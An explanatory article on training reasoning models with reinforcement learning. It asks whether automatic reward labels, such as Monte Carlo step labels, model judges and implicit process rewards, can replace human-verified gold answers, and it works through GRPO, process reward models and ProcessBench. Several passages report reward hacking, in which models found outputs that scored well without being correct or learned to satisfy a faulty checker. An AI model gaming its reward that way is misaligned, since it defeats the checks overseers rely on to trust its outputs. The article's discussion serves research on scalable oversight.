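# Can automatically generated reward labels replace human-verified answers in training and overseeing reasoning models?

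## What is a gold answer, and why try to do without it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, each try receives a score, and training makes high-scoring tries more likely. In mathematics, a short program usually assigns the score by comparing the model's final answer with a *gold answer*, which people have supplied or verified as correct. In programming, the score comes from running the model's code against a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

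The method became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company's researchers started with a base model (one trained only to predict text) and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following a required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

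The recipe requires someone to have the answers first, and many researchers are now looking for rewards that don't require them. The main candidates are the model's agreement with itself, checking by other models, supervision from weaker models or easier problems, and mechanical checks such as running a program or verifying a formal proof.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, includes a problem in which a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. Calling it x gives x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14, which is the gold answer.

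During training, the model receives the question but not the 14. With DeepSeek's settings, it produces 16 attempts, which differ because the sampling is partly random. Suppose four end in 14, nine end in 7 because they expand 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, and three end in other numbers. The program finds the final answer in each attempt, compares it with 14, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working, so an attempt that made two mistakes and reached 14 by luck would also get a 1.

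DeepSeek then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group and computes an *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. In the example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each attempt that reached 14 has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every word in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model limit these changes.

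The advantages depend heavily on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

When all sixteen attempts are right, or all sixteen are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. No attempt counts as better than another, so the rewards provide no training signal. A gold answer is therefore useful only on problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

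Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Some researchers drop the division for that reason. Doing so weakens the signal from hard questions on which one attempt in many succeeds, and the model may have the most to learn from those questions.

Developers choose training problems with this arithmetic in mind. In early 2026, for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Several wanted a model to succeed on a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. As a model improves, fewer gold answers therefore remain useful, and somebody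 has to find and answer harder problems.

### Measuring accuracy

The sixteen attempts also illustrate the usual measures of accuracy. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is right, here 25%. *Pass@k* counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, so with k = 16 the fraction problem counts as solved. *Maj@k* counts a problem as solved only if the most frequent final answer among k attempts is right. Here that answer is 7, which is wrong, so the problem counts as failed.

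Voting usually helps more than that. DeepSeek's model went from 77.9% to 86.7% on the AIME when the researchers took its most common answer instead of a single one. Pass@k measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post, GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model since superseded, solved six very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

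A gap between the two measures can hint at what training has done. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, on a model small by current standards, reinforcement learning raised maj@k and left pass@k unchanged. The paper concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent without giving the model new abilities. If that holds more widely, training with gold answers mostly selected among things the model could already do, and a selection method that doesn't need them, such as a majority vote, might do as well. Some methods use the vote as a reward. On the fraction problem, they would reward the nine attempts with the algebra slip.

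### Judging attempts and judging steps

A program that grades against gold answers works only on problems that have them, so researchers also train *reward models*, which predict quality and can score attempts at new problems. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether an attempt's final answer is correct. A *process reward model*, or PRM, scores each step. If an attempt goes wrong at 6x − 7, a good outcome model gives the whole attempt a low score, while a good process model accepts the lines before the mistake and rejects the line that contains it.

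Outcome models learn from attempts that a program has graded against gold answers. For their process model, Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral. They then used each model to choose the most promising of 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The process model's choices were correct 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. A majority vote among the attempts, with no reward model, was correct 61.3% of the time.

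The two reward models were trained on quite different data, which makes them hard to compare. A smaller controlled experiment removed this difference by using the large process model in place of human labellers, and step labels still gave better results. Outcome models also did better when trained on the large model's verdicts on whole attempts than on whether final answers matched the gold answer, apparently because the large model could catch wrong reasoning behind a right answer. However, the large model had itself been trained on human step labels.

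DeepSeek nevertheless kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training. Its researchers had seen that, during long training, models found outputs that scored well without being correct, a failure known as *reward hacking*. Checking outputs against a gold answer is a cruder method, but it is harder for a model to exploit.

### What verified answers cost

Step labels are the expensive kind of label. Lightman and colleagues released theirs as PRM800K, which holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 67 labels per problem. They had collected 1,085,590 but excluded those used for quality control and those that labellers could not complete. Labellers had to pass a 30-question screening test, and they saw the gold final answer to each problem, so even the human step labels depended on gold answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025)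 cite this expense as a reason to label steps automatically, and add that most automatic methods still need gold answers.

Final answers cost less because one answer can be used to grade any number of attempts. DeepSeek's mathematics set had about 26,000 questions, while its training run used about 5.3 million attempts across all subjects. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task for newer and harder material, with $20,000 possible but rare. Those prices cover the task and its grader, which often involve more than an answer to a mathematics problem. DataAnnotation, which recruits contractors for such work, advertises mathematics projects starting at $40 an hour.

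At $200 to $2,000 each, a set of 26,000 tasks would cost between $5.2 million and $52 million, which a large laboratory can afford. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to write. Cost is therefore a weaker argument against gold answers than it appears from the PRM800K figures, at least for well-funded developers. The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried more about quality. One start-up founder said that finding experts was not especially hard but managing them and checking their work was. A researcher asked how anyone could be sure that contractors were not simply using language models, in which case a laboratory that didn't check the work would be paying human rates for a model's answers.

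### Tasks beyond the answer key

Some tasks would lack gold answers even with a larger budget. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness is hard to determine. A proof has no final number to compare, and two good proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software as other tasks where several outcomes may be acceptable.

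Other questions have a single right answer that few people can supply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, reached the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost below $3.

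Somebody already had the answers to these problems. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed its parameters, so they could rerun their existing code. The physicists stress that a concrete calculation with a checkable answer comes only late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it. Training on gold answers rewards only that last stage.

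*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge on their own. Yang and colleagues note that when a task is near or beyond expert difficulty, human evaluators may need another model's help to find errors in a model's work. That help is of limited use if both models make the same mistakes.

### Errors in the gold answers

Experts also get answers wrong. Chandra and colleagues initially marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it finally missed. When they checked with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. Because they started from disagreements between the model and the experts, they would not have caught an error that both made.

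Larger collections contain errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. In June 2026 an update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. An error can be in a problem's wording rather than its answer, so the share of wrong gold answers was probably lower than 42%. Step labels can also be wrong. DeepSeekMath estimates that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect, based on a discussion among the dataset's users.

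A wrong gold answer harms training when it matches a mistake the model tends to make. Suppose the key to the fraction problem gave 7. The nine attempts with the slip would each have an advantage of +0.88 and the four correct ones would each have −1.13, so training would push the model towards the mistake. If the key gave 15 instead, no attempt would match it (assuming the three strays are other numbers), so all sixteen rewards would be zero and the problem would only waste computing.

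### Improving, and knowing it

Gold answers are used to measure models as well as to train them, and a method can do without them for one purpose and still rely on them for the other. For example, in ScalePRM, Rahman and colleagues had a model check each attempt 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained process reward models on the resulting labels without using gold answers. A small mathematics model trained with rewards from the best of these reward models averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained with gold answers.

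So a model can improve when trained with rewards that don't use gold answers to its training problems. The researchers could tell because the six benchmarks had gold answers, and because human experts had marked the errors in a separate test of the reward models. On a task whose answers nobody knows, the same training might bring the same gain, or it might teach the model to give answers that a faulty checker accepts. Researchers would have no scores like 47.4 and 43.9 to show which had happened.

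## How are reasoning steps labelled automatically, and where does the gold answer enter?

Most automatic methods label a reasoning step by checking whether a model can continue from it to a verified final answer, called the gold answer. If it can, the step is probably sound. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure that most later methods copy or adapt. Its subtitle includes the words "without human annotations", which is true of the step labels, but the final answers still came from people.

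### Monte Carlo labels

Researchers call the procedure *Monte Carlo* labelling, after the general name for estimating a quantity by random sampling. It works like this:

1. Cut an attempt after step t.
2. Give the problem and the first t steps to a language model, the *completer*, and sample k continuations, each running to a final answer.
3. Compare each final answer with the gold answer.
4. Divide the number of matches by k.

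As a formula, with a* for the gold answer and a_j for the final answer of continuation j, the score of step t is

c_t = (number of continuations with a_j = a*) / k

A *soft label* is the score itself, a number between 0 and 1. A *hard label* is 1 if at least one of the k continuations succeeds (c_t > 0) and 0 otherwise.

In one of the attempts at the fraction problem that ended in 7, the second step, 5x = 2(3x − 7), is correct, and the third, 5x = 6x − 7, contains the slip. If two of eight continuations from the second step reach the correct answer, 14, and none of eight from the third step do, the second step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, while the third gets 0 for both. The second step's soft label is low, even though the step is correct, because the completer often makes the same slip on the next line.

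Wang, Li and colleagues used the procedure, with eight continuations per step, to label about 440,000 attempts at training problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems for school students). They trained a process reward model on the hard labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, whose accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. Both reward models got their labels from gold answers that people had already supplied, so judging steps instead of whole attempts added about two percentage points without more human labelling.

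### Finding the first error faster

The procedure uses a lot of computing, since an attempt with 16 steps and eight continuations per step needs 128 continuations. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google reduced the computing needed with OmegaPRM, described in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). The method relies on a suggestion from Lightman and colleagues that a process reward model only needs labels up to the first wrong step. A binary search can find that step without testing all the others.

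Suppose the first error in a 16-step attempt is at step 11. The search first samples eight continuations from the end of step 8. At least one reaches the gold answer, so the error comes later. None succeed from step 12, so the error is somewhere in steps 9 to 12. A test at step 10 succeeds and a test at step 11 fails, so the error is at step 11. The four tests use 32 continuations, a quarter of the 128 needed to test every step. In general, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM, where k is the number of continuations per test and M is the number of steps.

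Luo and colleagues also avoided throwing the continuations away. Each continuation, joined to the steps before it, is a complete attempt in its own right, and if it ends in a wrong answer the algorithm can search it for an error too. The result is a tree of partial solutions with many branches. To decide which continuation r from a partial solution s to search next, the algorithm computes

Q(s, r) = α^(1 − MC(s)) · β^(len(r)/L)

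where MC(s) is the Monte Carlo score of s, len(r) is the length of the continuation in tokens (words or pieces of words), and α, β and L are constants, set at 0.5, 0.9 and 500. A 500-token continuation gets a value of about 0.83 if seven in eight continuations from the same point succeed, and about 0.49 if only one in eight does. The search therefore favours mistakes that the model usually avoids, which Luo and colleagues expected to be the most useful for a reward model to learn from. A second term adds weight to points that the search has rarely visited.

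With the same computing budget, testing every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. The team trained on a random 1.5 million of the OmegaPRM labels, all from the 12,000 training problems in MATH.

According to the abstract, the method raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, a test set of 500 MATH problems. The 51% is for the model on its own, while the 69.4% comes from a vote among the final answers of 64 attempts per problem, with each vote weighted by the reward model's score. An ordinary majority vote over 64 attempts reached 67.2%, so the reward model added 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500, and voting added the other 16.2. With an open model, Gemma 2 27B, the reward model added 3.5 points to the majority vote. Reward models trained on other step labels did no better. For Gemini Pro, training on the human labels in PRM800K added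 0.4 points to the majority vote, and training on the Math-Shepherd labels added nothing.

### The line that needs a gold answer

Luo and colleagues' method needs a gold answer for every question. Their list of limitations therefore includes the heading "Human supervision is still necessary", which is more accurate than their abstract's claim that the process "operates without any human intervention or supervision". The algorithm scores a partial solution by dividing the number of correct continuations by the total, and it needs the gold answer to identify the correct ones. On the fraction problem, a completer might return six continuations ending in 7 and two ending in 14. Without the answer key, the score could be 6/8 or 2/8.

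The rest of the algorithm depends on MC(s), which the binary search uses to choose which half to keep and the formula for Q takes as an input. Luo and colleagues also used the gold answers before the search, to filter the questions. They sampled 32 attempts at each question and dropped questions where all the attempts were right or all were wrong, since Monte Carlo labels are least reliable there.

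### Lucky and unlucky continuations

A Monte Carlo score measures how often a particular model reaches the correct answer when it continues from a step. This is related to whether the step is correct, but the labels can be wrong in both directions. A continuation from the faulty line 5x = 6x − 7 might find x = 7, substitute it into the original fraction, get 7/14 instead of 2/5, then go back and reach the correct answer, 14. The faulty line would then get a hard label of 1. A correct step in a hard problem may also get a 0 because the completer is too weak to solve the rest.

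More sampling doesn't fix this for hard labels. Suppose each continuation has a 5% chance of rescuing a wrong step, and a 10% chance of finishing from a step that is correct but leaves difficult work to do. If the continuations are independent, the error rates are 1 − 0.95^k and 0.9^k:

| Continuations per step | Wrong step labelled correct | Correct step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 66% |
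| 8 | 34% | 43% |
| 32 | 81% | 3% |

Wang, Li and colleagues saw the first of these effects when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step, hard labels from their largest completer agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added more continuations, which they attributed to wrong steps getting positive labels. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added.

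They also found that the labels got much worse when the completer had not trained on the questions it was completing, and concluded that a completer should see the questions in advance. Human answers can therefore affect the labels through both the comparison and the completer's training data.

Binary search can cause a lucky continuation to mislabel more steps. Suppose the real error is at step 5, but one continuation from step 8 happens to recover and reach the correct answer. The search then accepts steps 5 to 8 and moves to the second half of the attempt, where it marks a later step as the error. Testing every step would have mislabelled only the steps from which a continuation recovered.

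*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often twelve open models of the time reached a right answer through wrong steps. Among solutions with correct final answers, human experts found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two sets include problems up to olympiad level. Current models are far stronger, so these rates are probably out of date, but it matters for labelling that a matching final answer was weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems.

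### What ProcessBench measures

ProcessBench is mainly a test of whether a model can find mistakes. It has 3,400 solutions, and for each one the model must point to the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score, called F1, combines the model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on flawless ones, using the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on flawless) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on flawless)

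A model that accepts every solution gets 100% on the flawless ones and 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is zero.

The labels came from people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Three of them marked each solution, and the team added a fourth and a fifth if the first three disagreed. The team dropped about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The annotators worked with reference solutions and gold answers because they hesitated over the harder problems without them. The team also discarded the solutions (under 1%) in which the annotators found no mistake but the final answer didn't match the key. So even this test of step labels relies on gold answers, and it may leave out the cases that are hardest to judge.

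### Monte Carlo, model-judged and human labels

The same group, the Qwen team at Alibaba, then used ProcessBench to compare ways of labelling steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter reward models on four sets of labels. The first two, the public Math-Shepherd data and a larger set the team made, had Monte Carlo labels. For the third, the larger model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct directly judged each step of the attempts in the team's own set. The fourth was PRM800K.

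| Step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model-judged | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The last column gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the reward model picks one of eight attempts. A majority vote over the same eight attempts scored 66.2%, better than any of the four.

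The fairest comparison in the table is between the model-judged labels and the team's own Monte Carlo labels, because both cover the same attempts. The judged labels scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench. The human labels covered different problems and attempts, so part of their lead could come from the data. They still scored highest overall with the fewest samples, and they did better relative to the team's Monte Carlo labels on harder problems. The human labels scored 68.2 against 74.0 on GSM8K, but 44.3 against 19.8 on Omni-MATH.

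Best-of-8 accuracy gives a different ranking, with the team's Monte Carlo labels first and the human labels behind the model-judged ones. The differences are small, but Zhang and colleagues attribute them to Best-of-8 counting only final answers, so that a reward model loses points if it rejects a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. They tested this on ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but wrong steps. The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8% of these on average, and the model trained on human labels in 38.2%. The Math-Shepherd model's weakness here is serious because checking against a gold answer already catches wrong final answers, so a process reward model is most useful where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong.

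They traced the problem to the Monte Carlo labels, which train a model to predict whether an attempt will eventually succeed. Such a model is called a *value model* in reinforcement learning and is useful for planning. A process reward model should instead judge whether the current step is correct, and that doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

This view is also relevant to the choice between hard and soft labels, on which results conflict. The Math-Shepherd team found no substantial difference. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, a model trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference on noisy data, but a clear advantage for hard labels after they removed much of the noise. They argue that a correct step should be labelled 1, and that giving a correct but difficult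 step a soft label of 0.25 makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues removed the noise by *consensus filtering*, keeping an attempt only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judging model agreed on where the first error was. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 attempts. A reward model trained on this subset did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model-judged labels.

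In that experiment, adding gold answers to a model's judgment reduced the amount of data needed but didn't produce a better error-finder. The team's released models used the same filter and had more favourable results. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.5, while the judging model, which is ten times larger, scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. Filtering for agreement with gold-based labels may be part of the reason. The released model also beat the majority vote by 1.4 points in the best-of-8 test.

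*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters labels by comparing a weak completer with a strong one, because a step's label can depend on which completer is used. In one example, a question about two perfect squares that differ by 133, an attempted solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. The weak completer continues from this step and gets a wrong answer. The strong one gets numbers that aren't whole, switches to the correct factors, 19 and 7, and reaches the gold answer, 205. Monte Carlo labelling would therefore mark the faulty step as wrong with the weak completer but correct with the strong one.

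Wang, Liu and colleagues keep a step only if the weak and strong completers give it the same hard label. A step usually gets a positive label if even the weak model can reach the correct answer from it, and a negative one if even the strong model can't. They tested this on the steps of 50 questions from PRM800K. The weak completer's labels were 78.2% accurate, the strong completer's 83.4%, and the labels on which they agreed 94.1%. The last figure covers only the steps that were kept, and the steps removed because the completers disagreed are likely to be the hard ones.

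A reward model trained on about 5,000 filtered samples then worked nearly as well as one trained on 300,000 unfiltered samples. When they picked the best of eight attempts on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, their accuracy was 75.2% and 75.5% respectively. Producing the small set took about one forty-fifth of the computing, but much of that saving had little to do with the filter. In a simpler version of the experiment, training on 5,000 random samples gave 73.1% accuracy, and training on 5,000 filtered ones gave 74.1%. The model that scored 75.2% had also first been trained as an outcome reward model on about 600,000 questions, with attempts graded against gold answers. And each completer's label still came from checking whether a continuation matched the gold answer.

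*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) uses more samples for harder problems. The researchers start with 16 continuations from the beginning of a problem and add more until over ten are correct. This stopping rule requires the gold answer, because it counts correct continuations. Some steps that PRM800K's annotators had marked as wrong still led to a correct answer at least once, so the researchers compared the score after a step with the score at the start of the problem. Human experts chose 0.5 as the threshold for this comparison, to separate good steps from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues, who used the raw score, got their best results by accepting any step with at least one success.

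Noisy labels are still a problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models on ProcessBench, where one trained on pseudo-labels got a very low F1. The Qwen team's process reward model still did best overall, helped by its large supply of step labels.

### Step rewards from graded attempts

It is also possible to get a reward for each step without labelling any steps. *Implicit process rewards*, which *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced, come from two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The other trains on whole attempts that a program has marked as right or wrong. The reward for token y_t, given the tokens before it, is

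r(y_t) = β · log( π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) )

where π_φ is the probability that the trained copy gives to the token, π_ref is the reference copy's probability, and β is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the token more likely. Added up over an attempt, these rewards give its total score, and training pushes the total up for correct attempts and down for wrong ones. Nobody decides which tokens deserve the credit. The division among them is a by-product of fitting the total. In the 2024 experiments, adding step labels brought no further improvement.

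*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to reinforcement learning under the name PRIME. In each round, the main model produces four attempts per problem, and a program grades them against a gold answer or a set of tests. PRIME uses these grades to update the reward model, which then scores every token, and trains the main model on both the token scores and the grades. Because the reward model keeps learning from new attempts, the main model has less chance to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, a problem DeepSeek worried about with learned reward models. Updating a conventional process reward model this way would require new step labels in every round.

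PRIME raised the average score on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0% in 240 training steps. The same training with grades alone raised it to 36.9%. PRIME also needed about 2.5 times fewer samples to reach the same reward during training. So it used gold answers more efficiently, but it still needed a gold answer or a set of tests for every problem.

Implicit rewards, at least in their early form, are poor at finding errors. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two reward models that the PRIME team had trained in advance scored about 31 on ProcessBench. In PRIME itself, a reward model that started as a plain copy of the main model and learned during the run worked better than one of these. ProcessBench may therefore be a poor guide to how much a reward model helps in training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly argues for judging reward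 models by their effect on the models that learn from them.

Ordinary training on final answers may already provide some of this step-level signal. If several attempts in a group begin the same way, their average reward is a Monte Carlo score for that beginning. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that standard GRPO already provides a rich set of step-level rewards, and questions whether separate ones are worth adding.

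A method described as working without step-level labels can still need a gold answer for every problem. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) puts several methods in a group that works without such labels. One of them, FreePRM, creates pseudo-labels for steps from the correctness of the final answer. Another, Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models, has the model evaluate its own reasoning.

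### Labelling questions that have no gold answer

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, labelled attempts at questions without an answer key. They first trained a verifier on 100 attempts at each GSM8K question, grading each attempt against the gold answer. The verifier learned to predict, from any partial attempt, how likely the final answer was to be correct. This prediction serves the same purpose as a Monte Carlo score but requires no continuations, and the verifier doesn't need the answer key once it is trained.

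A step gets its label from the change in the verifier's confidence:

Δ_t = ( f(first t + 1 steps) − f(first t steps) ) / f(first t steps)

where f is the predicted chance of success. If confidence drops by half or more, the method marks the new step and everything after it as wrong. Suppose the verifier gives the fraction attempt a 30% chance after 5x = 2(3x − 7) and a 5% chance after 5x = 6x − 7. The drop is 83%, so the line with the slip gets a 0. In a test on arithmetic errors, where the two sides of an equation didn't match, this rule caught 90% of the errors, and 85% of the steps it flagged were really wrong. Arithmetic slips are among the easier errors to detect, so the result says little about faulty logic.

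The method takes little compute. It processed an average of 127 tokens to label each GSM8K attempt, compared with 2,808 for Monte Carlo labelling. For MATH, the averages were 273 and 21,626.

Lu and colleagues then had a language model write 7,000 new mathematics questions. These had no gold answers, so Monte Carlo labelling could not have used them, and the team labelled attempts at them with the verifier instead. They added these labels to the GSM8K ones, trained the verifier further, and tested how often it picked a correct solution from five candidates. With candidates from three models, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.4% to 63.1%, from 76.0% to 78.2% and from 85.2% to 86.8%.

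The source of the improvement is less clear. Lu and colleagues also trained a fresh model only on step labels that the verifier had produced for GSM8K. That model scored 1.3 to 2.7 points lower than the verifier, so training on the labels reproduced most of the verifier's performance but did not improve on it. The new questions may have helped by giving the verifier more varied training examples. The experiment did not test 7,000 extra questions with gold answers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the lack of gold answers reduced performance. The verifier had also been trained to grade problems like those in the test, using the GSM8K training set, which has 7,473 questions with answers.

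## What do the remaining human answers contribute?

AutoPSV could label new questions without an answer key because its verifier had already been trained with one. Many methods described as automatic similarly depend on earlier human input, so counting only the gold answers in the last stage of training can badly understate what people contributed. Human-supplied material has at least four uses, and a method that eliminates one usually retains some of the others.

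The most visible use of the remaining human answers is *grading attempts*. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a single answer to grade 1,024 attempts in every training step, or about two million over 2,000 steps.

Gold answers also help developers choose problems. Developers need them to identify problems that the model always or never solves, which provide no training signal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 attempts at each candidate problem and kept only the problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times. Without such a filter, many gold answers can have no effect on training. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) gave a small Qwen model a batch of 256 problems. Only 164 had both right and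 wrong attempts, so the gold answers to the other 92 did not affect the update.

A third use is *steering the run*. Developers score models on benchmarks with gold answers to compare settings and decide which saved copy of the model to keep. Choosing when to stop matters most in label-free training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy consistently rises and then falls if the rewards come from the model itself.

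Human answers may also have helped train the starting model or the verifier, long before reinforcement learning begins. A model's training text contains textbooks, worked solutions and sometimes the test questions themselves.

### A ladder of receding supervision

Yang and colleagues describe the gradual withdrawal of people from training as a ladder with five levels:

| Level | What happens at this level |
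|---|---|
| L0 | People supply judgments for individual cases |
| L1 | An evaluator based on human judgment scores many attempts |
| L2 | Rewards no longer depend on human evaluation |
| L3 | Tasks and environments also appear without continued human design |
| L4 | Model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together, as an ideal |

The ladder tracks the ongoing human effort a method requires while the model learns. Yang and colleagues state that it does not measure capability, reliability or alignment, or how much human knowledge went into the system earlier. A method could therefore rank high on the ladder and still owe most of its success to verified answers used to prepare the model. To find out how much each use of human answers matters, researchers have removed or corrupted the answers at one stage and measured the effect on accuracy.

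### Training on one labelled problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues used the answer to a single problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a large amount of mathematical text. They filled each training batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight attempts at each copy. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as when it was trained on 1,209 problems including that one. Across six mathematics benchmarks, its average rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with all 1,209.

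The team used more than one human answer to get this result. To pick promising problems, they first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied. They also used benchmark scores to choose which saved copy of the model to report. The ranking mattered less than one might expect, since almost every problem they tried alone raised MATH500 accuracy by roughly 30 points or more. The two clear exceptions were a problem whose listed answer was wrong and one that was too hard for the model.

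The top-ranked problem asks for the speed of the wind on a sail. Its last step is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Wang and colleagues trained with four different answers to this problem and recorded the best score on each benchmark:

| Answer used for grading | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
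|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 12.8, from the answer key | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 12.7, the correct value | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| A large number the model never gives | 64.4% | 9.6% |

With the large number, every attempt scores zero, so grading has no effect. The model still improved by 28 points because the training included an *entropy bonus*, a term that encourages varied outputs. Training with the bonus alone gave 63.4%. A usable answer added about 10 points on MATH500 and 8 on AIME. Rewarding 4 led to worse results than giving no reward at all.

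Much of the improvement came from tidier output. Wang and colleagues tried a *format reward*, which rewards any final answer that the grading program can find, right or wrong. With the sail problem, this raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the program checked the answer (in the run they chose by average score). So about four fifths of the gain on MATH500, and about two thirds of the gain across the six benchmarks, needed no gold answer. Some of the improvement didn't require training either. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its MATH500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the problem raised it to 79.2%.

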